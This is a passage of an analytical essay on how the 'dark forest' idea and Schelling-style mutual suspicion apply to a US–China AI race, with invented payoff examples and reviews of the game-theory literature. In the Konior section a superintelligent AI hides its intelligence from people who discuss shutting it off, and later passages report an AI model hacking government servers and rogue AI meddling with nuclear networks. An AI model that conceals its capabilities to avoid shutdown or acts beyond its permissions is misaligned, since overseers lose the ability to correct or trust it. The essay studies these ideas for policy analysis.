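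In Liu's theory, the dark forest arises from conditions that every civilization faces, and nobody creates it. Ferguson instead calls it a forest "of China's devising", which leaves American behaviour out of the explanation.

### Ferguson's later case for arms control

Ferguson (2026) takes American behaviour into account again. *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, a Hoover working paper from June, describes two barely controlled AI races, one between companies and one between superpowers. Ferguson compares the companies to the Mafia families in *The Godfather* and the superpowers to the United States and the Soviet Union around the time of the Cuban missile crisis. His reasoning about the superpowers is closer to the chain of suspicion than anything in the 2020 column.

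The paper starts from Anthropic's model Mythos, which had found serious flaws in widely used software. Ferguson argues that the United States would have this capability at least six months before China. Xi might therefore reasonably expect an American cyberattack before China finished building up its own forces. To avoid that, China might act first, most obviously by taking control of the Taiwan Strait and of TSMC, which makes nearly all of the world's most advanced chips. Ferguson writes that China might not need to invade, since it could begin by claiming the right to collect customs duties on Taiwan's imports and daring the United States to object.

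This sequence only requires China to think that the United States might be planning an attack. Ferguson still attributes part of the danger to the "paranoid psychology" of Marxist-Leninist leaders, but he calls China's fear rational and tells the United States to restrain itself. He wants the two governments to negotiate AI arms control, including an agreement to stop models as capable as Mythos from spreading. The Soviet Union put off such talks until it had caught up in nuclear weapons, but Ferguson thinks China has reason to talk sooner, because being behind leaves it open to attack.

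Although he had welcomed a cold war in 2020, he was now arguing for a way out of it. He still distrusted the Chinese leadership but had begun to ask how the United States looks from Beijing.

Ferguson's 2020 column rejected "rivalry-partnership", an idea that Eric Schmidt had put forward, on the grounds that China wasn't interested. In October 2026 Ferguson and Schmidt published the *Foreign Affairs* essay on rival AI empires with Lisa Klaassen, a doctoral candidate at the Oxford Internet Institute. Part of the essay resembles Liu's second axiom. In Huxiu's translation, the essay says that AI has made scarcity decisive again, because progress depends on limited supplies of energy, minerals, chips and capital.

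Infobae's *China, Estados Unidos y la carrera por un nuevo tipo de imperio* (2026) presents scarcity as a mostly internal threat. Its summary argues that empires rarely fall to an outside enemy and more often exhaust themselves defending what they hold. On this view, the outcome may depend on who can afford the race, not on who first builds an AI as capable as a human. That leaves little room for a technological explosion that settles everything at once.

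Their example of a sudden technological leap is the British battleship *Dreadnought*, launched in 1906. It was so advanced that it made the rest of Britain's fleet obsolete, which gave Germany a chance to catch up. Britain then nearly doubled its naval spending between 1900 and 1914. In Luo Ji's account, a weak civilization becomes dangerous through its own leap, whereas in this case the leader's breakthrough helped its rival. The authors suggest limits on AI models that could be used for cyberattacks or to design biological agents, but warn that compliance would be hard to supervise.

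### Machines that hide

Bogna Konior, a Polish media theorist at NYU Shanghai, uses the dark forest to think about communication. She published a first version of her theory in 2020 and developed it in a chapter called *The Dark Forest Theory of Intelligence*. The chapter opens with the advice from Deng that Ferguson also mentions, to hide one's strength and bide one's time. It then discusses the scene in which the Trisolarans discover that humans can think one thing and say another. Konior suggests that human intelligence may lie in this ability to decide what to reveal and what to keep secret.

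She extends the idea to suspicion between people and AI in *Conversations on lifestyle*, an interview with the digital theorist David Cecchetto. A superintelligent AI would find people already talking about switching it off, so it would see them as potentially hostile and hide how intelligent it was to stay safe.

Konior says this creates a test no AI can pass, since an AI that shows no sign of superintelligence might be hiding it. Cecchetto compares the test to a witch hunt, where nothing the accused does can prove her innocent. A government could reason the same way about a rival's secret AI projects. If its spies found nothing, it could take that as a sign that the rival was good at hiding them.

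Konior (2026), in *The Dark Forest Theory of the Internet*, traces the theory to a computer simulation that Liu wrote in the early 1990s. Liu represented each civilization as a single point, scattered 350,000 of them across a radius of 100,000 light years, and ran the simulation for hours on his home computer to see how they would develop. The result convinced him that deadly conflict between civilizations was unavoidable. But a simulation like this only shows what follows from the rules its author chose, so it is not independent evidence for those rules.

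Konior accepts the grim result and extends it to all communication, which she thinks always produces some kind of conflict. In *The Dark Forest Theory of the Internet, and two other books*, Gauntlett describes looking for a way out and being startled that Konior's book ends by recommending silence, deception and concealment. Konior acknowledges that she departs far from the novels. She tells Cecchetto that Liu applied the theory only to remote civilizations that share almost no values, and that the internet does not come up in the trilogy.

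Konior reports that Chinese audiences were very receptive to her theory. They recognized from experience the idea that an intelligent person does not always speak plainly.

### What each side borrows

Chinese and Western writers draw on different parts of the trilogy. The answers on Zhihu use the plot of the third novel to warn about weakness at home. Ferguson's 2020 column and Riley's essay use the axioms of the second novel to explain relations between states. These are a few essays and one popular thread, so they may not represent what most readers on either side think.

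Writers use the chain of suspicion less than its fame suggests. The Zhihu writers and Ferguson in 2020 were sure that the other side was hostile, and Riley turns the chain into a problem of one-sided sharing. Lee's article and Ferguson's 2026 paper keep the idea that one side's fear can frighten the other, though the paper bases its case on Cold War history. The Chinese scholars who write about arms races and strategic suspicion reach much the same idea, also without relying on Liu.

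Western writers mostly leave out the idea of hiding, though Konior keeps it. In his essay, Riley uses a weaker form of the argument for striking first, as a reason to obstruct a rival's AI.

Both groups also tend to leave out Luo Ji's exception for Earth. Writers on Zhihu cast the United States as Trisolaris, which puts it on a different planet from China, so the exception no longer applies. Ferguson quotes the speech about the hunters and Riley restates the theory behind it, but neither mentions the exception, which Luo Ji makes in the same conversation.

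## How can mutual suspicion make two peaceful states race?

Fifty years before Liu published *The Dark Forest*, American strategists worried about the same chain of suspicion between the United States and the Soviet Union. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, a paper for the RAND Corporation, Schelling (1958) asked whether two governments that both preferred peace could reason their way into a war. He reused the paper as a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980), first published in 1960.

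The chapter begins with a householder who takes a gun downstairs at night to investigate a noise and meets an armed burglar. Both would be glad if the burglar left. But the burglar may think the householder wants to shoot him, or may think the householder expects *him* to shoot, and so on, until one of them fires in self-defence. Schelling points out that business partners who could each run off with the firm's money and gangsters who suspect each other of talking to the police have the same problem.

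### A worked example

Suppose two states, A and B, must each choose to race (push AI ahead at the expense of safety) or restrain (hold back). The numbers in this table are invented, and higher numbers are better.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | A gets 4, B gets 4 | A gets 0, B gets 3 |
| **A races** | A gets 3, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

Both states like mutual restraint best. Racing alone brings a lead, but also more risk from hastily built AI, so its payoff is only 3. The worst outcome for either state is to hold back while the other races.

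Let *q* be the chance, in A's estimation, that B will race. If A restrains, it can expect 4(1 − *q*) on average. If it races, it can expect 3(1 − *q*) + 2*q*, which is 3 − *q*. Restraint is at least as good when

4(1 − *q*) ≥ 3 − *q*, or *q* ≤ 1/3.

The threshold comes from comparing two mistakes. A loses one point if it races when B would have restrained, and two points if it restrains when B races. A should therefore restrain as long as it thinks B is at least twice as likely to restrain as to race.

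Suppose A thinks there is a 0.2 chance that B is a committed racer, a state that would race whatever A did. If that is A's only worry, its expected payoff is 3.2 from restraint and 2.8 from racing, so it restrains.

But a peaceful B might also race because it is afraid of A. Let *r* be the chance that a peaceful B does this. Then

*q* = 0.2 + 0.8*r*,

which passes 1/3 once *r* exceeds 1/6. If *r* is 1/4, for example, *q* is 0.4, and racing is worth 2.6 against 2.4 for restraint. A now races even though it is peaceful itself and thinks B is probably peaceful too.

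The chain of suspicion starts here with A's doubt about B's intentions (the 0.2), followed by A's doubt about what B thinks of A's intentions (reflected in *r*). It can continue because a peaceful B will make the same calculation about A. At every further level, a peaceful state races only if it thinks there is more than a one-in-six chance that a peaceful rival will race. The chain stops at any level where the doubt is smaller than that, so even an endless series of doubts will not cause a race unless the doubts are large enough.

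Anything that reassures a peaceful rival lowers *r*. That includes talk, whose effects the economists Sandeep Baliga and Tomas Sjöström have modelled. Inspections could also lower the 0.2.

### When fear feeds on itself

Schelling first tried to write the regress as an endless series of probabilities, one for each "he thinks I think". He gave this up because no rule generates the series. Each probability is a separate guess, and a player can make only as many guesses as he has the time and "intellectual stamina" for. The same objection applies to Luo Ji, who says the doubts can go on and on but never says how large any of them is.

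Schelling then tried a simpler game. He gave each player a fixed chance of attacking when he shouldn't, through madness, a mistake or a hidden wish for war, and assumed both players knew both probabilities. Each player scored 1 for peace, 0.5 for a successful surprise attack, 0 for a simultaneous attack and −0.5 for being caught by surprise.

With these payoffs, the players tolerate any chance below one half. If both chances are 0.2, peace is worth 0.64 to each player and attacking is worth 0.4, so neither chooses to attack. If one player's chance rises to 0.8, the other attacks in self-defence. The first player would still have preferred peace, but expects this attack and so attacks too. Fear never raises the chances step by step, from 0.2 to 0.3 and then 0.4. Nobody chooses to attack unless at least one player has a good enough reason from the start.

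This result depends on Schelling's assumption that two rational players who can see that peace is best for both will choose it. He admits that the assumption is questionable if peace is only slightly better than a surprise attack. Below the threshold, racing is possible but not inevitable. In the worked example, two peaceful states that know the chance of a committed racer is only 0.2 can both safely hold back. But if each expects the other to race, both will race and both will have guessed correctly.

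Schelling did find ways for each side's fear to increase the other's. A nervous householder is more likely to shoot by accident. The burglar sees this and gets nervous too, which frightens the householder further. Something similar can happen to a government whose members vote on whether to attack and differ in how much danger they will tolerate.

Even a calm, united government can get into this kind of spiral if its warning system is imperfect. A radar crew determined never to miss a bomber will sometimes mistake a seagull for one. When a government feels more threatened, it tells its crews to act on weaker evidence, which makes a false alarm more likely. That puts the other government in more danger, so it starts acting on weaker evidence too. The process may settle down or keep escalating, depending on how strongly each side reacts.

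An intelligence agency that looks for secret AI projects faces the same trade-off. It may miss a real project if it demands too much evidence, or mistake a commercial data centre for a military one if it demands too little. In the incident CCTV reported, a chatbot raised this kind of false alarm when it wrongly identified a merchant ship's cargo as nuclear material. Such errors seem more likely to cause trouble than officials following a chain of doubts to its fifth or sixth level.

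Schelling's suggested remedies include helping the adversary. The richer side might pay to improve the other's warning system, or visibly weaken its own ability to attack by surprise. He compares this to two wary partners who each keep a padlock on their shared vault. If one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy him one, because otherwise they can't do business.

### The stag hunt and the security dilemma

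The worked example has the same structure as the "stag hunt", a story by the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) applied the story to international politics. A group of hunters will all eat well if they trap a stag together. If one leaves to chase a rabbit, he gets a smaller meal and the others get nothing. Everyone prefers the stag, but a hunter who doesn't trust the others to stay will chase a rabbit.

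Jervis, an American political scientist, found officials reasoning in these terms in a British army memo of 1903 about building railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. If only Britain built one, it would gain a defensive advantage, and if only Russia did, it would gain an offensive one. If both did, they would spend a lot of money and be no better off. The memo concluded that Britain should build, but never mentioned the possibility that neither country would. An argument for racing in AI can go wrong in the same way, by comparing victory with defeat and leaving out mutual restraint.

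The stag hunt fits only states that prefer mutual restraint to winning. If racing alone were worth 5 in the worked example, A would do better to race whatever it believed about B. The game would then be a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by defecting even if certain the other will cooperate. A government that expects the first self-improving AI to bring a permanent lead might see its choice this way. Then the chain of suspicion would explain very little of the race, and reassurance alone would not stop it.

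Jervis adds that states also face the security dilemma, which Rousseau's hunters don't. Britain needed a navy strong enough to keep its shipping lanes open. But a navy that strong could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade, whatever the British intended.

The dilemma eases when defence is easier than attack, or when states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. In 1914 Europe's leaders felt pressure to move early because they believed that attacking first would bring a quick victory. Jervis writes that if they had known how much trenches and machine guns strengthened the defence, they would have rushed to their own trenches instead of attacking. AI makes defensive and offensive tools hard to tell apart, because a model that finds software flaws helps defenders repair them and attackers exploit them.

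### What Liu adds

Zhang refers readers to a 2019 article by Stephen Benedict Dyson, a political scientist at the University of Connecticut, for a detailed comparison of Luo Ji's theory with the work of Kenneth Waltz, the leading neorealist. Waltz's reasoning, like Luo Ji's, allows for a conflict that nobody wants. *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2023) quotes his argument that a state of war can exist even if all states "seek only to ensure their own safety".

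Yet Waltz thought that nuclear deterrence could keep states at peace, while Luo Ji's theory leaves "attack on sight as the only safe strategy", as Dyson puts it in *Why you should be reading Liu Cixin, China's hottest science fiction writer* (2015). Dyson adds that weaker civilizations are safe only while others don't know they exist. On Earth, many weak states survive even though other states know they exist.

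Much of the difference comes from how badly a trusting player can lose. In the worked example, a state that restrains while its rival races gets 0. Let that payoff be *c* instead. Restraint then makes sense when

*q* ≤ 1/(3 − *c*).

The threshold is 1/3 when *c* is 0, as before. It falls to 1/10 when *c* is −7 and to 1/100 when *c* is −97. Under Ye Wenjie's first axiom, extinction is worse than any finite payoff, so the threshold is zero and the slightest doubt is enough to make a state race.

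If a one-in-a-million chance that B is malicious already justifies shooting, A doesn't need to consider what B thinks of A. The chain of suspicion then matters only if A has somehow become certain of B's goodwill. It matters more when the stakes are moderate enough that A can tolerate doubt about B's intentions alone, but not combined with doubt about B's fear of A.

Jervis regards the fear of being exploited as the main force behind the security dilemma. He thinks states can bear more of it than people can because they are harder to kill, and he quotes Adam Smith's remark that "there is a great deal of ruin in a nation." In the example, raising *c* from 0 to 1 lifts the threshold from 1/3 to 1/2. A country that could recover from falling behind in AI can therefore risk trusting a rival more than one that expects to lose everything.

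Liu also adds the technological explosion, which makes a rival's power as unpredictable as its intentions. Jervis had already warned that a peaceful state might not stay peaceful, since leaders cannot bind their successors. Schelling had already described the regress of doubts, and Liu made it vivid.

### Mistakes that one side cannot see

Governments watch each other constantly, and can misread what they see. Acemoglu and Wolitzky, two economists at MIT, separate three problems that people often run together:

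- **Mistrust** is uncertainty about an adversary's preferences or capabilities.
- **Misperception** is seeing an adversary's actions inaccurately.
- **Misunderstanding** is uncertainty about what the adversary has seen, or about how much it trusts you.

In the worked example, mistrust is the 0.2 chance that the other state is a committed racer. When two peaceful states choose at the same time, Acemoglu and Wolitzky's formula for how much mistrust they can tolerate gives the same threshold of 1/3.

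They then let one state, A, move first while the other, B, watches and responds. A peaceful B copies whatever it thinks A has done. If A races, B races too and A gets 2. If A restrains itself, it gets 4 only if B is peaceful and reads A correctly. When B never misreads A, restraint makes sense for A as long as the chance that B is a committed racer is at most 1/2. That limit falls to 4/9 if B mistakes restraint for racing one time in ten, and back to 1/3 if B does so one time in four. Taking turns therefore makes peace easier, provided that each side sees the other's moves fairly clearly.

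Acemoglu and Wolitzky assume that a state may mistake restraint for racing but never racing for restraint. This assumption fits AI poorly, because governments also worry that a rival will race in secret.

The most striking results come from repeating the game, with the two states taking turns to move first. Suppose both are peaceful, but B mistakes restraint for racing one time in ten and does so in the first round. Since a committed racer always appears to race and a peaceful state rarely does, B raises its estimate that A is a committed racer from 0.2 to about 0.71, and it races when its turn comes to move first.

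What happens next depends on whether A knows about the mistake. If it does, it can excuse B's behaviour and keep showing restraint until B reads it correctly. Acemoglu and Wolitzky prove that two peaceful states will eventually settle into restraint when each can see the other's errors. If A doesn't know, it can't tell whether B is a committed racer, B misread A, or A is now misreading B. Its estimate of the probability that B is a committed racer rises to about 0.57, above the limit of 4/9, so A races too. Neither state ever learns of the mistake, and both race forever.

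Acemoglu and Wolitzky see a similar pattern in the dispute over Taiwan. At a security conference in 2022, the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, said that American policy had not changed but China's had. His Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe, blamed Taiwanese independence forces and outsiders for trying to change the status quo. When Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, most Americans thought the trip was consistent with existing policy, while China saw it as a major escalation. Each government could believe it was only responding to the other.

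Forgetting can help break the deadlock. If each new generation of leaders knows only the rival's latest move, one generation will eventually reason that such a long conflict could easily have begun by accident, and try restraint again. With the numbers above, leaders try again every four rounds under Acemoglu and Wolitzky's formula. If misreadings happen only one time in a hundred, leaders wait thirty rounds, because an apparently hostile act is then much stronger evidence of real hostility. This longer wait undercuts an earlier finding by the political scientist Andrew Kydd, who concluded from a one-round model that better information would make accidental conflicts between peaceful states a small share of all conflicts.

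These results assume that governments care only about the current round. A more patient government might accept a bad year or two to win its rival's trust and so escape the permanent race.

### Does deeper reasoning help?

In Luo Ji's account, civilizations become dangerous by thinking about how others see them, whereas Jervis worries about leaders who don't think about it enough. When senators asked Dean Acheson, the US secretary of state, about the treaty that created NATO in 1949, he said that only an aggressor had reason to fear it, and that any nation that objected should remember that "the guilty flee when no man pursueth". A government that reasons like this will treat a frightened rival's protests as proof of guilt.

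Jervis writes that by the 1970s most American decision-makers accepted that the Soviet Union might genuinely fear an American attack, and that this helped ease relations. But he warns that empathy can mislead. British leaders in the 1930s were so worried about provoking an insecure Germany that they treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances.

In *Higher-Order Reasoning under Intent Uncertainty Reinforces the Hobbesian Trap*, Kuusela and Roy (2024) used a computer simulation to test the effect of deeper reasoning. In a Hobbesian trap, named after the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, people attack because they fear being attacked. The simulation has two civilizations whose technology grows slowly, then quickly, and then levels off. At each step, one civilization, picked at random, can attack, hide or do nothing. It knows only roughly how advanced the other's technology is. An attack destroys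 the other civilization if it is weaker and within range.

A civilization loses 1 point if it is destroyed. A "selfish" civilization loses nothing by attacking, while a "weakly universalist" one, which gives some weight to others' lives, loses 0.1. Attacks became rare when they carried this small penalty, but they made up about half of all actions when they brought even a slight reward, because the stronger civilization kept hitting the weaker one.

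In Kuusela and Roy's simulation, each civilization reasons at one of two levels. At level 1, it assumes that its rival acts at random. At level 2, it assumes that its rival makes plans, but that the rival expects *it* to act at random. These two levels cover only the beginning of Liu's chain.

In their main test, which resembles a technological explosion, a strong civilization believes a weak one may soon overtake it. Selfish civilizations attacked every time, at both levels. At level 1, weakly universalist civilizations attacked more often the surer they were that the rival would overtake them. At level 2, they never attacked, because they could see that a rival with the same values would gain nothing by attacking them later.

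Kuusela and Roy then made each weakly universalist civilization believe that the other had a 50 per cent chance of being selfish. Attacks returned, even at level 2. The strong civilization attacked in 14 to 23 per cent of runs when it was nearly sure that the weak one would overtake it, and never when it thought this was unlikely. The weak civilization hid in 31 to 50 per cent of runs, up from 8 per cent or less.

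The results don't show that deeper reasoning made the trap worse, although the paper's title suggests it did. When intentions were known, the extra level of reasoning stopped the attacks, and doubt about intentions brought them back. Kuusela and Roy tested that doubt only at level 2, because a civilization that thinks its rival acts at random doesn't consider the rival's intentions. They therefore couldn't compare deep and shallow reasoning under the same doubt.

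The doubt was also large. In the worked example, a 50 per cent chance of facing a committed racer would justify racing even without a chain of suspicion. Even with that much doubt, the margin of error on the attack rates was nearly 25 percentage points, so the true rates might be close to zero. Each run tested only one decision, so the tests can't show suspicion building up over time.

Other assumptions make attacking more attractive than it usually is on Earth. Attacks arrive instantly and always succeed against a weaker target, and the civilizations cannot communicate. They know each other's locations, which is true of the United States and China but not of Liu's hunters. Kuusela and Roy conclude that international alliances such as the United Nations are essential to peace. They may be right, but a simulation with only two civilizations and no communication cannot test that conclusion.

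## Does it follow that a state should strike first?

Luo Ji's argument ends in an attack, which a state can rarely undo, whereas a state that races out of fear can slow down if the fear proves mistaken. Several researchers have checked whether the attack follows from the earlier steps of the argument, even in a universe like Liu's.

### Strangers who cannot talk

The philosophers Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis (2018) come closest to agreeing with Luo Ji. In *A Game of Stars*, they ask what could go wrong if humans sent radio messages to aliens. The usual warning, as the science writer Brian Koberlein explains, comes from the European conquest of the Americas, though aliens, unlike those Europeans, might not intend to conquer.

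Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis don't need to assume any such intention, because their argument starts from the difficulty of learning an alien language. People learn an unknown language by watching its speakers use it, noticing, for example, what someone looks at when they say a word. A radio signal from another star arrives without that context, and a reply may take decades or centuries. The two sides could exchange signals for a very long time and understand nothing. Since neither can find out what the other wants, they may fall into the Hobbesian trap, in which each side attacks because it fears being attacked.

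The two philosophers support this with a two-player model of the Cold War. Dam (2026) recounts in *First Attack, Final Offensive* that war is "risk-dominant" in this model, which roughly means that attacking is the better choice for a player who thinks the other side is equally likely to attack or hold back. Racing is also risk-dominant in the worked example. At even odds, racing is worth 2.5 points and restraint 2, although both states would prefer mutual restraint.

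Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis write that attacking first would be humanity's risk-dominant strategy, but that it "might be premature" to conclude that humanity ought to do it. The Cold War is a reason for caution, because war was risk-dominant in their model, yet the United States and the Soviet Union never fought a nuclear war. Assuming even odds is reasonable for a player who knows nothing about the other side, but those two governments knew a good deal about each other.

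Jebari later reached a more hopeful conclusion. In *Saved by the Dark Forest*, Jebari and Asker (2024) argue that finding one civilization nearby would suggest that many more exist unseen. If so many have survived, something may be preventing them from attacking each other. If two civilizations both reasoned this way, each would expect the other to hold back, and the trap would disappear.

Jebari and Asker leave open what the preventing mechanism is. Liu's hunters might have survived only because nobody has found them, in which case their survival isn't evidence of what happens after discovery. The argument works better for states, which can see who has survived and often why. Nuclear-armed rivals have lived in plain view of each other since 1949 without a nuclear war.

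### A strike that might fail

Luo Ji assumes that the hunter who fires first is safe afterwards. In changkun's model of two civilizations that have found each other, a strike succeeds with probability *s*. If it fails, the target strikes back with the same chance of success. Let *f* be the chance that the other side is going to strike. A civilization that waits dies with probability *f* × *s*. One that strikes dies only if its own attack fails and the reply succeeds, which has probability (1 − *s*) × *s*. If the strike itself costs little compared with extinction, attacking is safer when

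*f* > 1 − *s*.

If strikes work 90 per cent of the time, a civilization is justified in striking once it thinks the chance of being attacked is above 10 per cent. If they work 30 per cent of the time, it should wait unless it thinks that chance is above 70 per cent.

The formula no longer includes the size of the loss from extinction. In the worked example, an infinite loss meant that the slightest doubt was enough to justify racing, but only because the state that raced did not risk extinction. Here both choices can end in extinction, so assigning it a greater loss doesn't favour either of them. Fear for survival is an argument for striking only if the strike will probably work.

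changkun also simulated a universe in which civilizations learn from the attacks they see and then decide by these formulas. Civilizations that were not hostile attacked 68 per cent of those they found that were at least five times weaker, but only 1 per cent of their equals, and never a stronger one. Equals waited because they feared the return strike.

Overall, these civilizations struck first in 36 per cent of their discoveries. Without sudden leaps in technology the figure was 18 per cent, so Luo Ji is right that technological explosions make attacks more likely. But the rate fell to 14 per cent when other civilizations could easily see who had fired, and to 1 per cent when a strike cost a hundred times as much. changkun chose the settings and offers the simulation only as an illustration. If it is any guide to states, a strong state facing a weak but fast-growing one is more dangerous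 than two great powers that can both hit back.

### If everyone hides, who shoots?

The economics writer Noah Smith accepts that fear would make civilizations hide. In *The Dark Forest hypothesis is absurd*, Smith (2024) says this idea is much older in science fiction, and that Liu added the claim that exterminating others is rational. Smith compares the first idea to being afraid of "Space Hitler" and the second to deciding to become him.

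Smith's first objection is that the forest isn't dark, because space is mostly transparent. A powerful civilization could inspect every star with large telescopes or send probes, and destroy whatever it found, without waiting for a radio message. In the novels, clumsy, low-tech humans survive until someone deliberately broadcasts, which suggests that nobody is searching very hard. The most advanced civilizations might be hiding too, by not building anything visible from far away, but Smith asks who would then be doing the killing.

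The economists Navarro and Pereau (2026) offer a partial answer in *Game Theory Narratives of the Three-Body Trilogy*, where they model episodes of the plot as separate games. In one game, a civilization faces many others, each able to destroy a newly discovered planet anonymously. This is a "volunteer's dilemma", in which everyone gains if somebody does an unpleasant job, but each player hopes somebody else will do it.

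Suppose that each civilization gains ten times as much from the planet's destruction as it would lose by firing the shot itself. With a hundred civilizations, in the standard solution each one fires with a probability of about 2 per cent, and the chance that at least one fires is about 90 per cent. A star could therefore vanish soon after Luo Ji broadcasts its position even if nearly every civilization holds fire, so his experiment would not show that most of them strike.

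The game assumes that every hunter gains when the planet is destroyed and that nobody can trace the attack. Neither assumption fits the United States and China. Many countries would lose if either were badly damaged, and a major attack on one of them would have few plausible suspects.

Navarro and Pereau's other games build in the danger from the start:

- **The survival game.** Earth and Trisolaris know about each other and know that others may exist. Whichever one reveals its position invites destruction, so hiding is the best choice whatever the other does.
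- **The first-contact game.** When there are more than two civilizations, an Earth that reveals itself risks an attack by a third and gets a payoff of zero.
- **The deterrence game.** Luo Ji can reveal both planets' positions, which would certainly destroy both.

Given such payoffs, it makes sense to hide and to take Luo Ji's threat seriously. But the payoffs already assume that someone is attacking, so these three games cannot show that attacking is wise.

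### Unseen third parties

A hunter who fires may also attract attention. Dam quotes a 2015 paper in which Chao Yu warns that if a hunter shoots a child, "other high-level hunters may search for the shooter". Janne Korhonen similarly argued in 2013 that an attacker has to be right about several things at once, including that its weapons will destroy the target and that no undetected civilization will retaliate. Korhonen multiplies four such probabilities, so an attacker who is 95 per cent sure of each still has about a 19 per cent chance of being punished.

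Harvey Dam, a computer scientist at the University of Utah, has made this kind of objection precise. Dam asks what a civilization can conclude about another it has found if it can never be certain it has found everyone nearby. A third party it hasn't noticed might attack it, help it, or attack the other civilization, and might base that choice on what it has just watched.

Dam's example is about as favourable to striking as possible, because A knows that B will attack it at every opportunity. Time passes in steps, and A wants to survive as many as it can. When nobody attacks A, it survives a step with probability 0.9. B's attack kills A with probability 0.99, and A's strike destroys B with probability 0.9. Over three steps, A can expect to be alive at the start of 2.63 if it strikes and 1.91 if it does nothing, an advantage of 0.722 of a step for striking.

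Now suppose that an unseen third party would punish A for striking but protect it if it held back. Striking could then leave A worse off by almost 0.9 of a step. Let *w* be the chance that some unseen party acts at all. A can be sure that striking is the better bet, whatever else it believes about unseen parties, only when

0.722 × (1 − *w*) ≥ 0.9 × *w*, or *w* ≤ 0.445.

Above that threshold, striking might still be best, but A can no longer justify it with an argument about B alone. Dam proves that when an unseen party could be near enough to respond by the next step, the threshold is below one half for every course of action, including cooperation and doing nothing. The only exception is when A knows that every alternative would destroy A.

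In the example, the threshold falls to 0.398 over six later steps and to 0.039 over two hundred. The advantage of removing B levels off as the period lengthens, because something else will probably kill A before long, while a powerful protector might keep A alive almost indefinitely. The 0.039 figure therefore depends on the possibility of help. If unseen parties never help anyone, the threshold stays at about 0.47 over all three periods. If they are too far away to respond before the fifth later step, the six-step threshold rises from 0.398 to 0.768.

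Dam recommends neither striking nor restraint, and shows that unseen parties can sometimes make a strike safer. For instance, a strike might attract a weak attacker whose arrival leads a strong one to look elsewhere. The result does rule out Luo Ji's inference from facts about two civilizations to a rule for a universe full of them.

This point applies less to two states that already know each other. Dam agrees that a theory with a fixed list of players is appropriate when everyone able to act in time is already known. Washington and Beijing know which other governments have nuclear weapons, which are allied with whom, and roughly how each would react to an attack. They may misjudge those reactions, but they are unlikely to discover a new great power during a war.

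They could fail to notice smaller actors. In September 2026, experts from a US–China security dialogue warned that an AI system might tamper with the networks that control nuclear weapons or start a military cyberattack. According to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), they said the targeted government might have only minutes to work out whether its rival was responsible. Cory Alpert made a similar case in The Straits Times' *US v China* (2026), an opinion piece about AI systems that go rogue or fall into the wrong hands. Alpert cited news, which broke during Xi's visit to Washington, that an OpenAI model had hacked into Australian government servers.

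In Dam's model, an unseen party matters because it might punish or rescue the civilization that strikes. A rogue AI could do harm before any strike, by giving a government a false reason to launch one. Better knowledge of the rival's intentions would help only in part, because the government would urgently need to know who had carried out the attack it was responding to.

### Deterrence by sabotage

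The best-known AI policy proposal that involves striking first targets projects rather than populations. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear age's "mutual assured destruction." Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organization. Eric Schmidt is Ferguson's later co-author, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time.

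Their reasoning begins with superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that had it alone might quickly invent weapons that could overwhelm its rivals, perhaps even their nuclear forces. If that state lost control of the AI, everyone would be in danger. Rivals would therefore have reason to fear the project whether it succeeded or failed, and they would sabotage it before it was finished. A government that expects sabotage has little reason to bid for dominance.

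This argument hardly depends on a chain of suspicion. A rival that lost control of its AI would be dangerous even if its intentions were good, so learning that it was benevolent would remove only part of the fear. In that respect, MAIM is closer to Luo Ji's argument from the technological explosion.

Hendrycks and colleagues note that similar fears once led people to consider preventive war. Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed striking the Soviet Union before it became too strong. In the early 1960s, the US government considered crippling China's nuclear programme but decided against it. China tested its first bomb in 1964, and Kissinger was in Beijing seven years later. The episode shows that when a rival is about to gain a terrifying weapon, a great power that could interfere can hold back without disaster.

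MAIM resembles Luo Ji's threat to broadcast, since both are meant to make a bid for dominance self-defeating. But carrying out his threat would have doomed Earth as well, while a state that disables a rival's AI project doesn't automatically destroy itself. This difference makes MAIM's threat more believable, but also makes it easier for a nervous government to act too soon.

Luo Ji also had only one move, and it was final, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of responses. It starts with espionage and rises through covert sabotage and open cyberattacks to military force, which they think would probably be unnecessary. They want both sides to understand the ladder in advance so that neither mistakes a limited act for the start of a war. They also recommend building large data centres far from cities, keeping advanced chips away from rogue actors, and agreeing not to fortify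 data centres against attack. The last idea follows the 1972 treaty that kept the United States and the Soviet Union vulnerable to each other by limiting missile defences.

### Misjudging a rival's progress

A government can sabotage a dangerous project in time only if it knows that the project exists and how advanced it is. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold doubts that it would know this. His *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) describes two kinds of error. American officials might see China stockpiling advanced chips for an ordinary cloud computing service and wrongly conclude that China was close to superintelligence. Or they might miss a new model design that had brought China close.

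Arnold's example of an intelligence miss is DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model that surprised senior American officials in January 2025. It owed much of its success to better algorithms, which are harder to see from outside than chips and buildings. Arnold adds that a government would have to watch many separate laboratories, that a breakthrough might come too fast for anyone to respond, and that spying can itself provoke a crisis. A government spying to judge a rival's progress could also steal the rival's secrets and use them to speed up its own work.

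False alarms could be common even with good intelligence. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that a rival is close to superintelligence, and that the intelligence services raise the alarm 90 per cent of the time if it is and 10 per cent if it isn't. An alarm would then be correct only about a third of the time, because there are many more chances for a false alarm than for a true one. These numbers are invented, but any warning system for a rare event has this problem.

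Arnold describes how such doubts could build on each other. If the other side thinks we are close, it will attack, so we must attack first, and it knows that we are thinking this. This is the chain of suspicion applied to data centres. It is also Schelling's problem of the radar crew and the seagull, except that acting on a mistaken warning is now part of the official strategy.

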